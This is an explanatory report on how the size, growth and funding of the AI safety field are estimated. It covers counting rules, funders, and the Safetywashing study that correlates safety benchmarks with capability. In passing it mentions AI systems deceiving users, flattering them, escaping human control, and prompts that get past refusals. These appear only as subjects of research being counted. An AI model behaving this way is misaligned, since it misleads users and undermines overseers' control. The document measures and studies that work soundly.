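# The size, growth and spending of the AI safety field: how they are estimated and what the estimates show

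## What do these estimates measure, and why does anyone make them?

AI safety is work that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, but people disagree about which harms count. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an introduction by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, covers AI systems that pursue their own goals and escape human control, small groups that use AI to seize power, and people who use AI to help make a biological weapon. Others would add more immediate harms, such as chatbots that encourage users to hurt themselves.

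Some people in the AI safety field run experiments on AI systems. They look inside a model to see how it reaches an answer, test whether it can help someone break into a computer network, or try to train it not to deceive its users. Others draft laws, advise ministers or campaign. Others support this work through hiring, accounting and grantmaking.

Most people in the AI safety field work at AI companies, nonprofits, universities or government bodies. Frontier AI companies, which train the most advanced general models, have their own safety teams; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Independent nonprofits include Redwood Research, which does technical research on how to keep control of an AI system that might be working against its users, and Epoch AI, which publishes data on how fast AI is advancing. Universities have research groups, such as Stuart Russell's Center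 for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Governments have begun to employ specialists too, for instance at the UK's AI Security Institute.

Outside the companies and governments, one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, funds much of the work on AI safety. Older sources call it Open Philanthropy, its name until November 2025, so figures for the two describe the same money. Most of that money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. AI is one of about a dozen causes it supports, yet Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of who gives money to the field, describes it as "the biggest funder in the space by far".

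### Why nobody keeps an official count

Since 2003, EU law has required member states to send Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, yearly figures on research spending and staff, drawn from surveys and administrative registers. A scientist in Berlin who studies how language models deceive people probably appears in those totals. But the tables sort researchers by categories such as employer's sector, age and citizenship, and don't have a separate category for AI safety.

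Industry codes don't isolate AI safety work either. A statistics office gives each business a code for its main activity, and in Britain even AI as a whole has lacked one. For the *Artificial Intelligence Sector Study Methodological Annex*, researchers working for the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, had to use language models to identify AI firms from websites, news and official records. DSIT's *Digital and Technologies Sector Statistics* rely on a list of 107,082 named companies for much the same reason, since the codes either include irrelevant firms or miss relevant ones. A 2026 revision, which the Office for National Statistics describes in *UK Standard Industrial Classification of Economic Activities*, adds more detailed classes for software, including AI. That should make AI firms easier to find, but it will do little to identify AI safety work, because a safety team inside an AI company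 has the same code as its employer, while think tanks and universities have different ones.

The field also has no professional register, so its researchers can't be counted the way licensed doctors can. Anyone can call themselves an AI safety researcher, and many academics who work on the reliability of AI models never do.

That leaves the companies, which publish what they choose. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, grades AI developers on their safety practices. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), it asked them, among other things, for the approximate number of full-time technical staff on each of their safety teams. Five of the nine companies it graded returned the survey. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or supplied links. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+". It said that team worked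 on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from talking a model out of its restrictions. The survey had asked companies to keep such work separate from longer-term research, which is what most counters care about, so outsiders can learn almost nothing about that research from the figure.

### The units

Published figures often disagree because they measure different things.

A headcount is the number of people who do some of the work. A full-time equivalent, or FTE, is one person's full working time. *Wage in full-time equivalent (FTE)*, from the French statistics office Insee, gives the example of an employee who works for six months at 80 per cent of full hours, which is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 FTE. The two measures can differ widely in AI safety, where many academics and company engineers spend only part of their week on the subject. Ten professors who each spend one day in five on it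 make a headcount of ten but only two FTEs.

Estimates also depend on how they treat support staff. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the rulebook for official research statistics, separates researchers from technicians and other supporting staff, but people making unofficial counts each decide for themselves whom to include. Manifund's entry for Coefficient Giving shows how much this choice can change a count. Of the organisation's 217 staff, 119 work on grants, and 43 of those are on teams that focus on AI. Manifund added a share of the people in operations, communications and partnerships to get 75 FTEs. Depending on which staff are included, the number of people at Coefficient who "work on AI safety" could be 43, 75 or 217, though 217 would be hard to defend.

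People who make these estimates also split the field into technical and non-technical work. Technical AI safety is research on the AI systems themselves, such as training a model to report its own mistakes. Non-technical work covers policy, law, advocacy and strategy, such as drafting a bill on liability for AI accidents. Staff at a government institute who test models in order to advise ministers could count as either, and a careless estimator will count them twice.

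Spending estimates also depend on whether they count commitments or disbursements, which are the actual payments. Under the OECD's *Glossary of statistical terms and concepts of development finance*, a commitment is a firm written obligation backed by the necessary funds, and donors record the whole amount at once, however long the payments will take. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI over three years. This grant adds $68 million to a single year's total if counted as a commitment, or a little under $23 million to each of three years if counted as disbursements and paid evenly.

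The gap between money approved and money paid out can be even wider. Manifund cites a press report from September 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million. A journalist could report either figure as what the foundation "gave", although the first is almost four times the second.

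Last, a stock is how many people there are now, and a flow is how many arrive or leave over a period. If a field has 1,000 people in January, and 300 join and 100 leave during the year, the stock in December is 1,200. The field has grown by 20 per cent, though a reader who saw only the 300 newcomers would say 30. For a real case on a small scale, BlueDot Impact, which runs training courses in AI safety, told readers in October 2026 that it had gone from 6 to 20 people in six months. The stock is 20 and the net flow is 14. (Even this is less solid than it sounds: Manifund found 18 names on the organisation's staff page at about the same time, and the chief executive had written 15 in September.)

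Job advertisements are evidence of whom a company is trying to hire, but people sometimes read them as evidence of whom it already employs. Epoch AI analysed advertisements at the leading AI companies and found that sales and related roles had risen over a year from 17 to 31 per cent of Anthropic's openings. This does not mean that 31 per cent of Anthropic's employees worked in sales, and the same caution applies to counts of advertisements for safety researchers.

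### Who wants the figures

The most regular users are people who advise others on where to put a career or a donation. Many of them compare the world's problems by scale, neglectedness and tractability: how much good it would do to solve the problem, how few resources it already gets, and how much progress extra resources would bring. Coefficient Giving devised the approach, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns it into arithmetic, with "solvability" in place of tractability. The three factors multiply together:

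good done per extra person = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources per extra person)

The last term depends on headcount. One recruit enlarges a field of 100 people by 1 per cent and a field of 10,000 by 0.01 per cent. If the other two terms are equal, the recruit to the smaller field does a hundred times as much good. This assumes that a given percentage increase in the workforce produces the same progress whatever the field's size. 80,000 Hours thinks this pattern of diminishing returns is roughly normal, since people take the best opportunities first, but allows that returns might rise at very small scales. It also warns that neglect is a good sign only if other people have ignored a problem for bad reasons, because they may have looked at it and sensibly concluded that nothing could be done.

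A headcount does not have to be very accurate for this purpose. 80,000 Hours scores neglectedness on a logarithmic scale on which two points stand for a factor of ten, so 100 full-time staff score 8, 1,000 score 6 and 10,000 score 4. A count that is wrong by a factor of two therefore shifts the score by about 0.6. That error halves or doubles the estimated value of a recruit, but the problems being compared can differ by far more. 80,000 Hours gives the example of global health, which receives about $300 billion a year, and factory farming, which receives under $100 million.

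The choice of which resources to count matters more. 80,000 Hours normally scores only "direct effort", meaning people who set out to work on the problem, and accounts for indirect help from neighbouring fields in the solvability term. When staff numbers and spending give different scores, it uses the lower one, so 1,000 staff with $1 billion a year would score 4 rather than 6. In the 2025 announcement, Coefficient Giving instead defined neglectedness as the philanthropic resources a cause already attracts, which excludes company and government spending. By that definition, AI safety could stay neglected even if corporate safety budgets grew enormously.

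Journalists and campaigners use similar numbers to judge companies. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) wrote that the people whose job is to make AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", and called safety investment something like a rounding error beside the money going into more powerful systems. The Future of Life Institute's report card also considers staffing. In the July 2026 edition, the institute gave a failing grade to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, and recommended that the company build one. Axios reported the grades to a general readership the same month in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

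This use requires much more accurate data. An error of a factor of two would hardly affect a comparison between AI safety and malaria, but it could easily reverse the order of two rival laboratories, and outsiders have the least information about laboratories.

Economists also want these estimates because they ask how much a society should pay to reduce a small chance of catastrophe, and they can't tell whether it pays too little without knowing what it pays now. Coefficient Giving argued in 2025 that the rewards for a more capable AI system come quickly and go to the company that built it, whereas the risks are uncertain, distant and fall largely on other people. A company in that position will tend to spend less on safety than everyone else would like. This argument gives economists reason to suspect a shortfall, but they need spending estimates to judge its size.

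### Who does the counting

Most of the people who produce these estimates belong to the field or sympathise with it. Manifund funds AI safety projects and appears in its own table of funders. Epoch AI takes money from Coefficient Giving. The Future of Life Institute exists to reduce large-scale risks from technology. 80,000 Hours places the risk from power-seeking AI in its highest-priority class, and *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI* (Qureshi, 2025) lists "neglected and tractable" among the steps of its case for working on the problem.

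The interests of the people making an estimate probably affect it. Someone who wants recruits has a reason to prefer a low estimate, since it makes each recruit look more valuable. A funder may want a high estimate to show that its grants have built a large field. Insiders also know things that outsiders don't, such as which three-person nonprofits exist and which professors have moved into the subject.

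At least one interested party has corrected a figure against its own interest. 80,000 Hours quotes a 2025 estimate of 1,100 people, but argues that it is probably too low because it covers only organisations that call their work "AI safety". 80,000 Hours guesses that the total is a few thousand, which slightly weakens the claim that the field is neglected. Manifund labels many of its numbers as best guesses and asks readers to send corrections. Neither is an independent audit, and nobody has done one for most of the figures.

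These estimates measure how many people work on AI safety, how quickly their number is growing, and how much money companies, foundations and governments spend on it. People make them to compare that spending with the money spent on making AI more powerful, and to help judge whether the field is too small for the danger it exists to prevent or whether more people and money would arrive faster than it could use them well.

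## What counts as AI safety work?

Anyone counting AI safety workers must first decide which harms the work has to address, whether the researcher's purpose or the research itself determines if it qualifies, whether to include people who never use the label "AI safety", how to treat support staff, and how to count people who spend only part of their time on safety. Estimators differ on all five, and not all of them state their choices.

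### The five choices

The narrowest counts include only work on existential risk, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ends humanity's control over its future. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) is a research agenda with this focus, and it explicitly sets aside other safety and social problems. At the other end, Harding and Kirk-Giannini's *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which covers bias, privacy and misinformation as well as bioterrorism and rogue AI.

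Work to prevent deliberate attacks is also hard to classify. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) at one point describes AI safety as preventing "unintentional harm to life or critical systems". Read literally, this would class a team that stops hackers from hijacking a model as security staff, even though a hijacked model could do as much damage as a faulty one.

The choice of which harms to include can roughly double a count of AI safety papers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched the proceedings of twelve AI conferences and found 2,874 papers that used only the vocabulary of safety, 2,959 that used only the vocabulary of ethics, and 609 that used both.

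Counting AI safety work by purpose can give a different total from counting it by content, because two laboratories can run the same experiment for different reasons. Suppose both study how a language model stores facts, one to catch models that lie and the other to cut running costs. An estimator who counts by purpose includes only the first laboratory, while one who counts by content includes both. Purpose seems the better guide to what people will work on next, but outsiders mostly have to rely on what researchers say their purpose is.

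Most estimators start from a list of organisations, and they can easily leave out groups that don't call their work "AI safety".

The fairest option is probably to count support staff in proportion to the safety work they support, as Manifund did for Coefficient Giving. But this requires knowing how much of an organisation's work is on safety, which outsiders rarely do. Part-time contributors are hard to count for the same reason. An estimator who knows only an engineer's job title will usually count that engineer as 0 or 1, whatever share of the week they spend on safety.

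### Hilton's rules

One estimator did publish his rules. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, estimated for 80,000 Hours that the answer was about 400, and listed the guidelines he had tried to follow:

- People who are still building skills for a career in the field don't count.
- Researchers, engineers and other staff count if they seem to work directly on technical safety or on AI strategy and governance. Engineers who build AI systems that safety researchers might use don't count if the systems are mainly for something else.
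- Only time spent on potentially existential risks counts. Wider work on AI safety and AI ethics doesn't, even where it might help indirectly.
- People who work on other problems that could affect AI risk don't count. Examples are preventing wars between great powers, improving how institutions make decisions, and building effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers.

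Hilton applied these rules to himself. When a reader of an earlier version asked why so few people worked on the problem, he replied that he was being "quite strict" and wouldn't count the time he had spent writing about AI risk or the work of anyone else at 80,000 Hours. If an article persuades fifty engineers to move into AI safety, the engineers are therefore counted once they finish retraining, but the writer isn't. Hilton didn't think such writing was useless, and 80,000 Hours lists journalism among the "complementary roles" that support the field.

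Hilton's total includes advocacy, so the boundary is still hard to draw. A campaigner who lobbies for an AI law seems to count, but a journalist who explains why the law matters doesn't. Hilton also wasn't sure whether to count the operations staff of an AI safety organisation, but thought such ambiguities mattered much less than errors in the underlying data.

### Work that is hard to classify

Human-feedback training is probably the hardest case to classify. People compare a model's answers, and developers use these judgements to train the model towards the answers people prefer. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review of 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, cites a paper on the method as an example of work on controlling AI systems. The training can teach a chatbot to refuse to explain how to make a bomb. It also teaches the chatbot to follow instructions and write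 clear, useful answers, which is much of what customers pay for. Counting everyone at an AI company who works on it will give a far larger number than counting only those trying to prevent a catastrophe.

Interpretability is the study of how a model gets from its input to its output. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count most of this work as safety research, because someone who understands how a model works can better predict and steer it. They treat some explanations differently, since telling a person why an algorithm turned them down may help that person understand the decision without reducing any future harm. Roytburg and Miller point out that ethics researchers study much the same question under the name of transparency, so a search for "interpretability" alone would miss some of them.

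Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it fail. It matters for preventing misuse, since people use such inputs to get past a chatbot's refusals. But robustness is also an ordinary engineering goal, since a self-driving car needs to read unusual road signs correctly. The largest group of papers in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review deals with a related problem, noisy or unusual data. Few people who worry about extinction would count a paper on training an image classifier with mislabelled pictures as AI safety work.

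Content moderation looks more like customer protection than research, but it overlaps technically with work on graver harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both are in the training data. One filter can screen for both. If AI safety were defined by the severity of the harm, only part of an engineer's work on that filter would count, depending on what the filter caught. Even professionals who police online platforms have struggled to define safety because it depends so heavily on context, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI. A school and a hospital, for example, would accept different harms.

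The sharpest disagreement is over whether to count fairness and ethics work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini include research on bias but exclude work on who may legitimately hold power over AI and on justice for people it has already harmed, because neither is mainly about reducing harm. Some ethics researchers wouldn't want to be counted. Roytburg and Miller describe the argument that a focus on existential risk diverts money, talent and attention from people whom AI is hurting now. They also found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, so a broad count largely combines two groups that mostly work separately.

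### Can a test separate safety from capability?

One could try to avoid arguments about purpose by asking whether a measure of safety improves whenever models become more capable. If it does, a company can train a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after this practice and tests how many safety benchmarks allow it.

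They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put them in a table, *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test. After rescaling every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, they looked for the weighted mix of tests on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component or PC₁. The mix gives each model a single score:

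capabilities score of model *i* = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

This mix accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation among the chat models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, reversing scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. A value of 100 per cent means the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −100 that one is the reverse of the other. Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation is about as distinct from capability as another capability test. Ren and colleagues classed correlations below 40 per cent as low.

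| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Questions for research on supervising stronger models | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Knowing everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Resisting older kinds of trick question | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Resisting human-written prompts that bypass refusals | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
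| Not stereotyping when the facts are unclear | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks were closely tied to capability. The results did not match the usual idea of which work is central to AI safety. Benchmarks for human-preference training, which many companies call alignment, were closely tied to capability, while several measures of bias, which narrow definitions of AI safety leave out, were not. Benchmarks for adversarial robustness were closely tied to capability for some kinds of attack but not for others.

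The choice of metric could also reverse a result. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A common measure, the Brier score, adds together two terms:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *c*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *c* is the model's stated confidence and *p* is the share of answers it gets right at that confidence. A model that is 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time scores 0 + 0.24, while one that is 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time scores 0 + 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second looks better calibrated because lower scores are better. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, against 20.1 per cent for a measure that uses only the first term.

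Ren and colleagues blamed part of the confusion on "safety by association", the assumption that anything a safety team publishes is safety research. Estimators who count every member of a safety team make the same assumption.

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) summarised the paper on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, where two commenters raised substantial objections. One, nostalgebraist, argued that a correlation doesn't show how much scores vary. If every model scores nearly the same on a benchmark, nobody can advertise much progress on it, however well the rankings match. The other, shash42, objected that the correlations describe the history of AI more than the benchmarks. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety work, so the two could rise together without one causing the other. And if developers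 began to remove knowledge about weapons from their best models, the strong negative correlation for WMDP would turn positive. In reply, adamk largely accepted both points but defended the correlations as a practical starting point for finding problems that scale won't solve.

A headcount faces a further difficulty because a researcher can make a model more truthful while holding its size fixed, which is a real gain in safety even if truthfulness scores track capability across models. Ren and colleagues replied that researchers have often abandoned the norm of holding the model fixed. That seems a good reason to distrust companies' claims, but a weak one for leaving the researcher out of the count.

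Later studies support part of the finding. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates what a model believes from what it says under pressure. Across 27 models, more training compute went with higher accuracy (a correlation of 87.3 per cent) but lower honesty (−59.9 per cent), so a well-designed test can distinguish the two. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) examined 53 models and kept 48 benchmarks after quality checks. It found that some safety benchmarks follow capability, but that benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal, often correlated weakly with each other. The accuracy score on BBQ, often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, correlated more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests.

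*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about all such percentages. It examines R-Judge, which tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work. When models were scored by how often they correctly passed harmless records, the correlation with a general knowledge test was 0.85 for the first nine models but only 0.16 for twenty. Another way of scoring the same answers gave 0.71. Ren and colleagues' sample of 26 chat models, all from 2024 or earlier, is larger but still too small to rely on the exact figures. Nobody has turned these correlations into a rule for deciding which people to count.

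### One institute, four totals

A hypothetical institute with 40 full-time staff shows how much the definition matters. Six researchers try to detect AI systems that deceive their users, because they fear losing control of such systems. Four policy staff draft rules for the most powerful models for the same reason. Eight interpretability researchers spend half their time helping the deception team and half reducing errors in medical-scan software. Six engineers use human feedback to make a shop's chatbot more helpful. Five people study bias in hiring software, three build filters for abusive content, and eight work in management, finance and operations.

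The first estimator follows Hilton's rules, leaves out support staff, and counts only time spent on existential risk. The second counts each person whose work uses a familiar technical safety method, whatever its purpose. The third uses Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition and adds a proportional share of support staff. The fourth counts everyone at the institute because its name includes "AI safety".

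| Group | Staff | Existential risk only | Technical methods | Any harm from AI | Organisation's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception research | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Policy | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Chatbot training | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Hiring bias | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Content filters | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Support | 8 | 0 | 0 | 6.5 | 8 |
| **Total** | **40** | **14** | **23** | **32.5** | **40** |

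The support row counts 6.5 of the 8 support staff because 26 of the 32 other staff work on reducing harm (26/32 × 8 = 6.5). The 26 exclude the shop's chatbot team because its aim is a better product.

The largest total is almost three times the smallest, although every estimator counted correctly. If the whole field had this mix, the choice of definition would move its neglectedness score on the 80,000 Hours scale by about 0.9 of a point. Switching definitions can therefore matter as much as bad data, even if Hilton is right that ambiguities at the edge of a strict definition matter less. The label is the least stable basis for a count, because if the institute renamed itself the Centre for Responsible Computing, the fourth estimator might leave it off the list, and the total would fall from 40 to 0.

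### The case for each definition

The narrow definition suits someone who wants to know how much one more person would add to the effort against existential risk, because experts on biased hiring software are not much of a substitute for people studying how AI systems might escape control. Hilton made a version of this argument when he compared AI with biology. He said that much ordinary policy work on pandemics would also help against the worst ones, but he thought that much of the work on lesser AI harms had little bearing on existential risk. Anyone who instead thinks that lessons from today's content filters or fairness audits will carry over to far more powerful systems has a good reason to count more people.

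Harding and Kirk-Giannini disagree, arguing that many catastrophic risks are larger versions of harms that social researchers already study, such as damage to democratic processes. They also think the narrow definition works as gatekeeping, because when two teams run similar experiments, only the one already worried about catastrophe will describe its work in those terms. To the objection that a broad field would neglect catastrophe, they answer that work on catastrophic risk would still come first, though only if it did the most to reduce harm. This is a reasonable view of how to organise a field, but it doesn't settle how to count one. A donor who has already decided that extinction matters most still needs to know how many people work on it, which the broad total doesn't show.

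Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh add that equating AI safety with existential risk shuts out committed researchers, misleads the public and provokes resistance from people who doubt predictions of catastrophe. Their evidence that the field is already broad is weaker than it looks, because their search method was likely to find a lot of conventional engineering. They searched databases of mostly peer-reviewed papers for words beginning with "safe", "robust" and "align", and left out the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place.

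Critics also complain that narrow counts leave out people who belong in them. One reader of the LessWrong copy of the 80,000 Hours estimate objected that it left out many researchers whose work was "technically indistinguishable" from the work it included. An academic in technical AI safety complained that a later count of safety organisations missed university researchers who don't call their work AI safety, as well as many Chinese groups, some of which do. American "responsible AI" programmes might also belong in the count, depending on the definition. The academic suggested keeping the number but calling it the number of people working at AI safety organisations, and the estimator agreed that this was what it measured.

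## How many people work on AI safety?

Nobody knows exactly. The counts with a published method give about 400 people for 2022 and about 1,100 for 2025, and 80,000 Hours now guesses a few thousand. Only part of the rise from 400 to 1,100 comes from growth in the field, because the estimators also defined the field differently and some searched much more thoroughly than others.

### Counts before 2023

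80,000 Hours estimated in 2017 that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on how to make AI safe. Gavin Leech, a PhD student, argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) that this and similar estimates were too low because they left out academics whose work helped make AI safe but wasn't labelled "AI safety".

Existing lists of people were little help. Since late 2018, 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but as far as Leech knew, only 37 did this work full-time. A round-up of research for 2019 covered about 110 people. AI Watch, a public database by Issa Rice, listed 778 people, but many were inactive or worked on other risks, and its last big update had been in 2018.

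To catch the academics, Leech worked downwards from the size of the whole subject. Roughly 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and some fraction of their research would help with the problem of controlling very advanced systems. Leech split that fraction into parts that one could guess separately:

relevant share = (*C* × *CS* × *SL*) + (*S* × *SL*)

Here *C* is the share of AI research that aims at greater capability, and *S* is the share that aims at short-term safety, such as making today's systems reliable. *CS* is the share of capability research that also helps with short-term safety, and *SL* is the share of short-term safety research that also helps with the long-term problem. As an illustration, if *C* is 80 per cent, *S* and *CS* are 5 per cent each, and *SL* is 10 per cent, the relevant share is (0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.009, or 810 of 90,000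 academics. If *SL* is 20 per cent instead, the answer doubles to 1,620. Leech's inputs were guesses too, and Leech warns against trusting the model's average outputs.

Leech then assumed that a unit of this academic work was worth a fifth as much as a unit of dedicated work, which would make the 810 academics equivalent to 162 dedicated researchers. Even so, the estimated academic contribution was about the same order of magnitude as that of the dedicated groups.

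Some readers thought the discount should be much steeper. One replied that the core problems probably need people who are trying to solve them, and that dedicated researchers had done about 70 per cent of the valuable work. This reader also noted that Leech had named nine useful academic contributions from two decades, then two by dedicated researchers from 2019 alone that seemed more significant. Another remarked that nobody would call animal welfare well staffed just because so many academics study animals. Both objections concern the value of the academics' work, but an estimator still has to decide whether to count 810 people who each contribute a little as 810 workers, 162 or none.

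Stephen McAleese avoided that problem in September 2022 by listing organisations. For each one, McAleese estimated the number of researchers from staff pages, people who worked there, publications or LinkedIn, and gave low, middle and high figures. McAleese also searched six months of authors on the Alignment Forum and added about 80 people who were independent or belonged to groups not on the list. The total was about 300 technical and 100 non-technical researchers. Other guesses that year put the number of technical researchers at 100 to 200, and one came from multiplying ten groups by ten researchers each.

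Readers disputed the non-technical part of the estimate, and one thought 55 was more accurate than the 93 in an early version. McAleese removed two groups that seemed to have no full-time researchers and cut Epoch AI and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence from 10 to 4 each. But McAleese also added people the early version had missed, and kept the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, at 10 even after a reader insisted that it had far fewer people focused on safety. The final estimate of 100 therefore depends a good deal on who happened to comment.

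### Hilton's 400

Hilton's estimate for 80,000 Hours, which used strict inclusion rules, had two versions. The first, in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022), used only AI Watch. Hilton guessed what proportion of each organisation's listed staff worked directly on existential risk and estimated a total of about 300 people, with a 90 per cent interval of around 100 to 1,500. But a reader who checked AI Watch that autumn found that it lacked several well-known researchers and, apparently, whole organisations, including the Alignment Research Center and GovAI, a British institute that studies AI policy.

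In December 2022 Hilton raised the figure to 400, and in January 2023 he set out the method on the Effective Altruism Forum. He described the change as a better estimate and not as growth in the field. This time he used three sources:

- For AI Watch, he estimated the relevant staff of each organisation again, from the numbers of staff and researchers in the database, both overall and for 2022.
- For Leech's method, he split the organisations into technical and governance groups, adjusted the share of academic computer science that counted as relevant to fit his own rules, and added an estimate for academics outside computer science.
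- For McAleese's list, he moved a few organisations between categories to match the other two.

| Source | Technical FTEs (90% interval) | Governance FTEs (90% interval) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) | 347 |
| Leech's method | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) | 680 |
| McAleese's list | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) | 348 |
| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 | 419 |

He combined them with a geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product:

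technical: ∛(196 × 580 × 267) ≈ 312

governance: ∛(151 × 100 × 81) ≈ 107

The sum is about 419, which Hilton published as "around 400", and three quarters of it is technical. An ordinary average would have given 458, because the one large figure would have raised it more.

AI Watch and McAleese's list give almost the same total, 347 and 348, but this is partly luck, since AI Watch has nearly twice as many governance staff. Leech's method gives about twice their total. Some of the excess is academics, and some may come from overstated staffing figures. Readers of an organisation-by-organisation count by Leech complained that it listed 40 people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose page showed 9 research staff, and 41 at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where one reader counted 24 including visitors. Leech answered that the count included policy staff and PhD students and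 that some of the numbers were out of date.

Hilton's interval for the total was 200 to 1,000. To combine the ranges from the three sources, he assumed that each was roughly lognormal, meaning that an estimate is as likely to be too high by a factor of two as too low by the same factor. If the sources were independent measurements, that assumption would give a range of only about 230 to 760. The wider interval is more believable because the sources rely on overlapping lists of organisations and probably miss many of the same people.

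He also estimated the number of people in complementary roles, such as operations and management, by comparing the number of researchers with total staff at organisations where AI Watch had enough data. The mean was 770, which he rounded to 800, but the 90 per cent interval, 2 to 2,357, is so wide that it is almost uninformative. Still, the central estimates for researchers and complementary roles add up to about 1,200 people in 2022, more than the next roster found in 2025.

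Hilton spent about two days on all this, and thought more work wouldn't change the answer enough to affect anyone's decision.

### McAleese's 2025 roster

McAleese published a new estimate, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, in September 2025. To find organisations, McAleese used Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports, then visited their websites. McAleese estimated each organisation's staff from its team page, LinkedIn and published work, and called the figure "an intuitive guess". For AI companies, McAleese looked mainly at research agendas and output.

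The first version listed 70 technical organisations with 645 FTEs. Excluding three that had closed left 620 FTEs. It also listed 45 non-technical organisations with 489 FTEs, for a total of 1,109, or about 1,100. Some of these figures are evidently guesses, since 29 of the 45 non-technical entries are multiples of five.

This roster also covers a wider range of work than the earlier one. In 2022 McAleese counted only work to reduce existential risk and explicitly excluded problems such as bias. The 2025 technical list includes work on robustness and on prompts that get past a chatbot's refusals, and the non-technical list includes the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and the AI Now Institute in New York, which study AI's effects on society much more broadly.

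The technical total depends far more on a few large organisations than on the many small ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40), the testing organisation METR (31), Google DeepMind (30), the interpretability company Goodfire (29) and Apart Research, which runs research sprints (30 after a correction), make up about a third of it. Another 38 groups of five people or fewer add up to only 128. If McAleese overlooked twenty more groups of three, the total would rise by 60, and a wrong estimate for one or two large employers could change it as much. Commenters thought the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were too low.

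### Checking the roster

Apart Research appeared twice in the first table, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. McAleese confirmed this was a mistake, and the revised version has a single entry of 30, which reduced the active technical total to 604. The rows of the first table add up to 649, not the printed 645, so the correction removed 20 FTEs but lowered the published total by only 16. The revision also lengthened the non-technical list to 49 organisations with 500 FTEs, and the headline estimate stayed at 1,100.

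Insiders corrected other entries. McAleese had put the Center for Human-Compatible AI at 10, but a researcher there estimated 18 technical FTEs. The Leverhulme Centre was listed at 25, but an employee said that much of its work was on ethics and the humanities and that perhaps a quarter was relevant to the risks from very advanced AI. A quarter would be about 6 people, close to the 4 that McAleese had settled on in 2022. McAleese offered to lower the 25.

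One comparison suggests that such errors can cancel out. A separate count of research posts found 32 at GovAI, 20 at Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive people, and 12 at the Center on Long-Term Risk. McAleese's figures were 40, 19 and 5. The figures for GovAI and the Center on Long-Term Risk differ noticeably, but both counts total 64.

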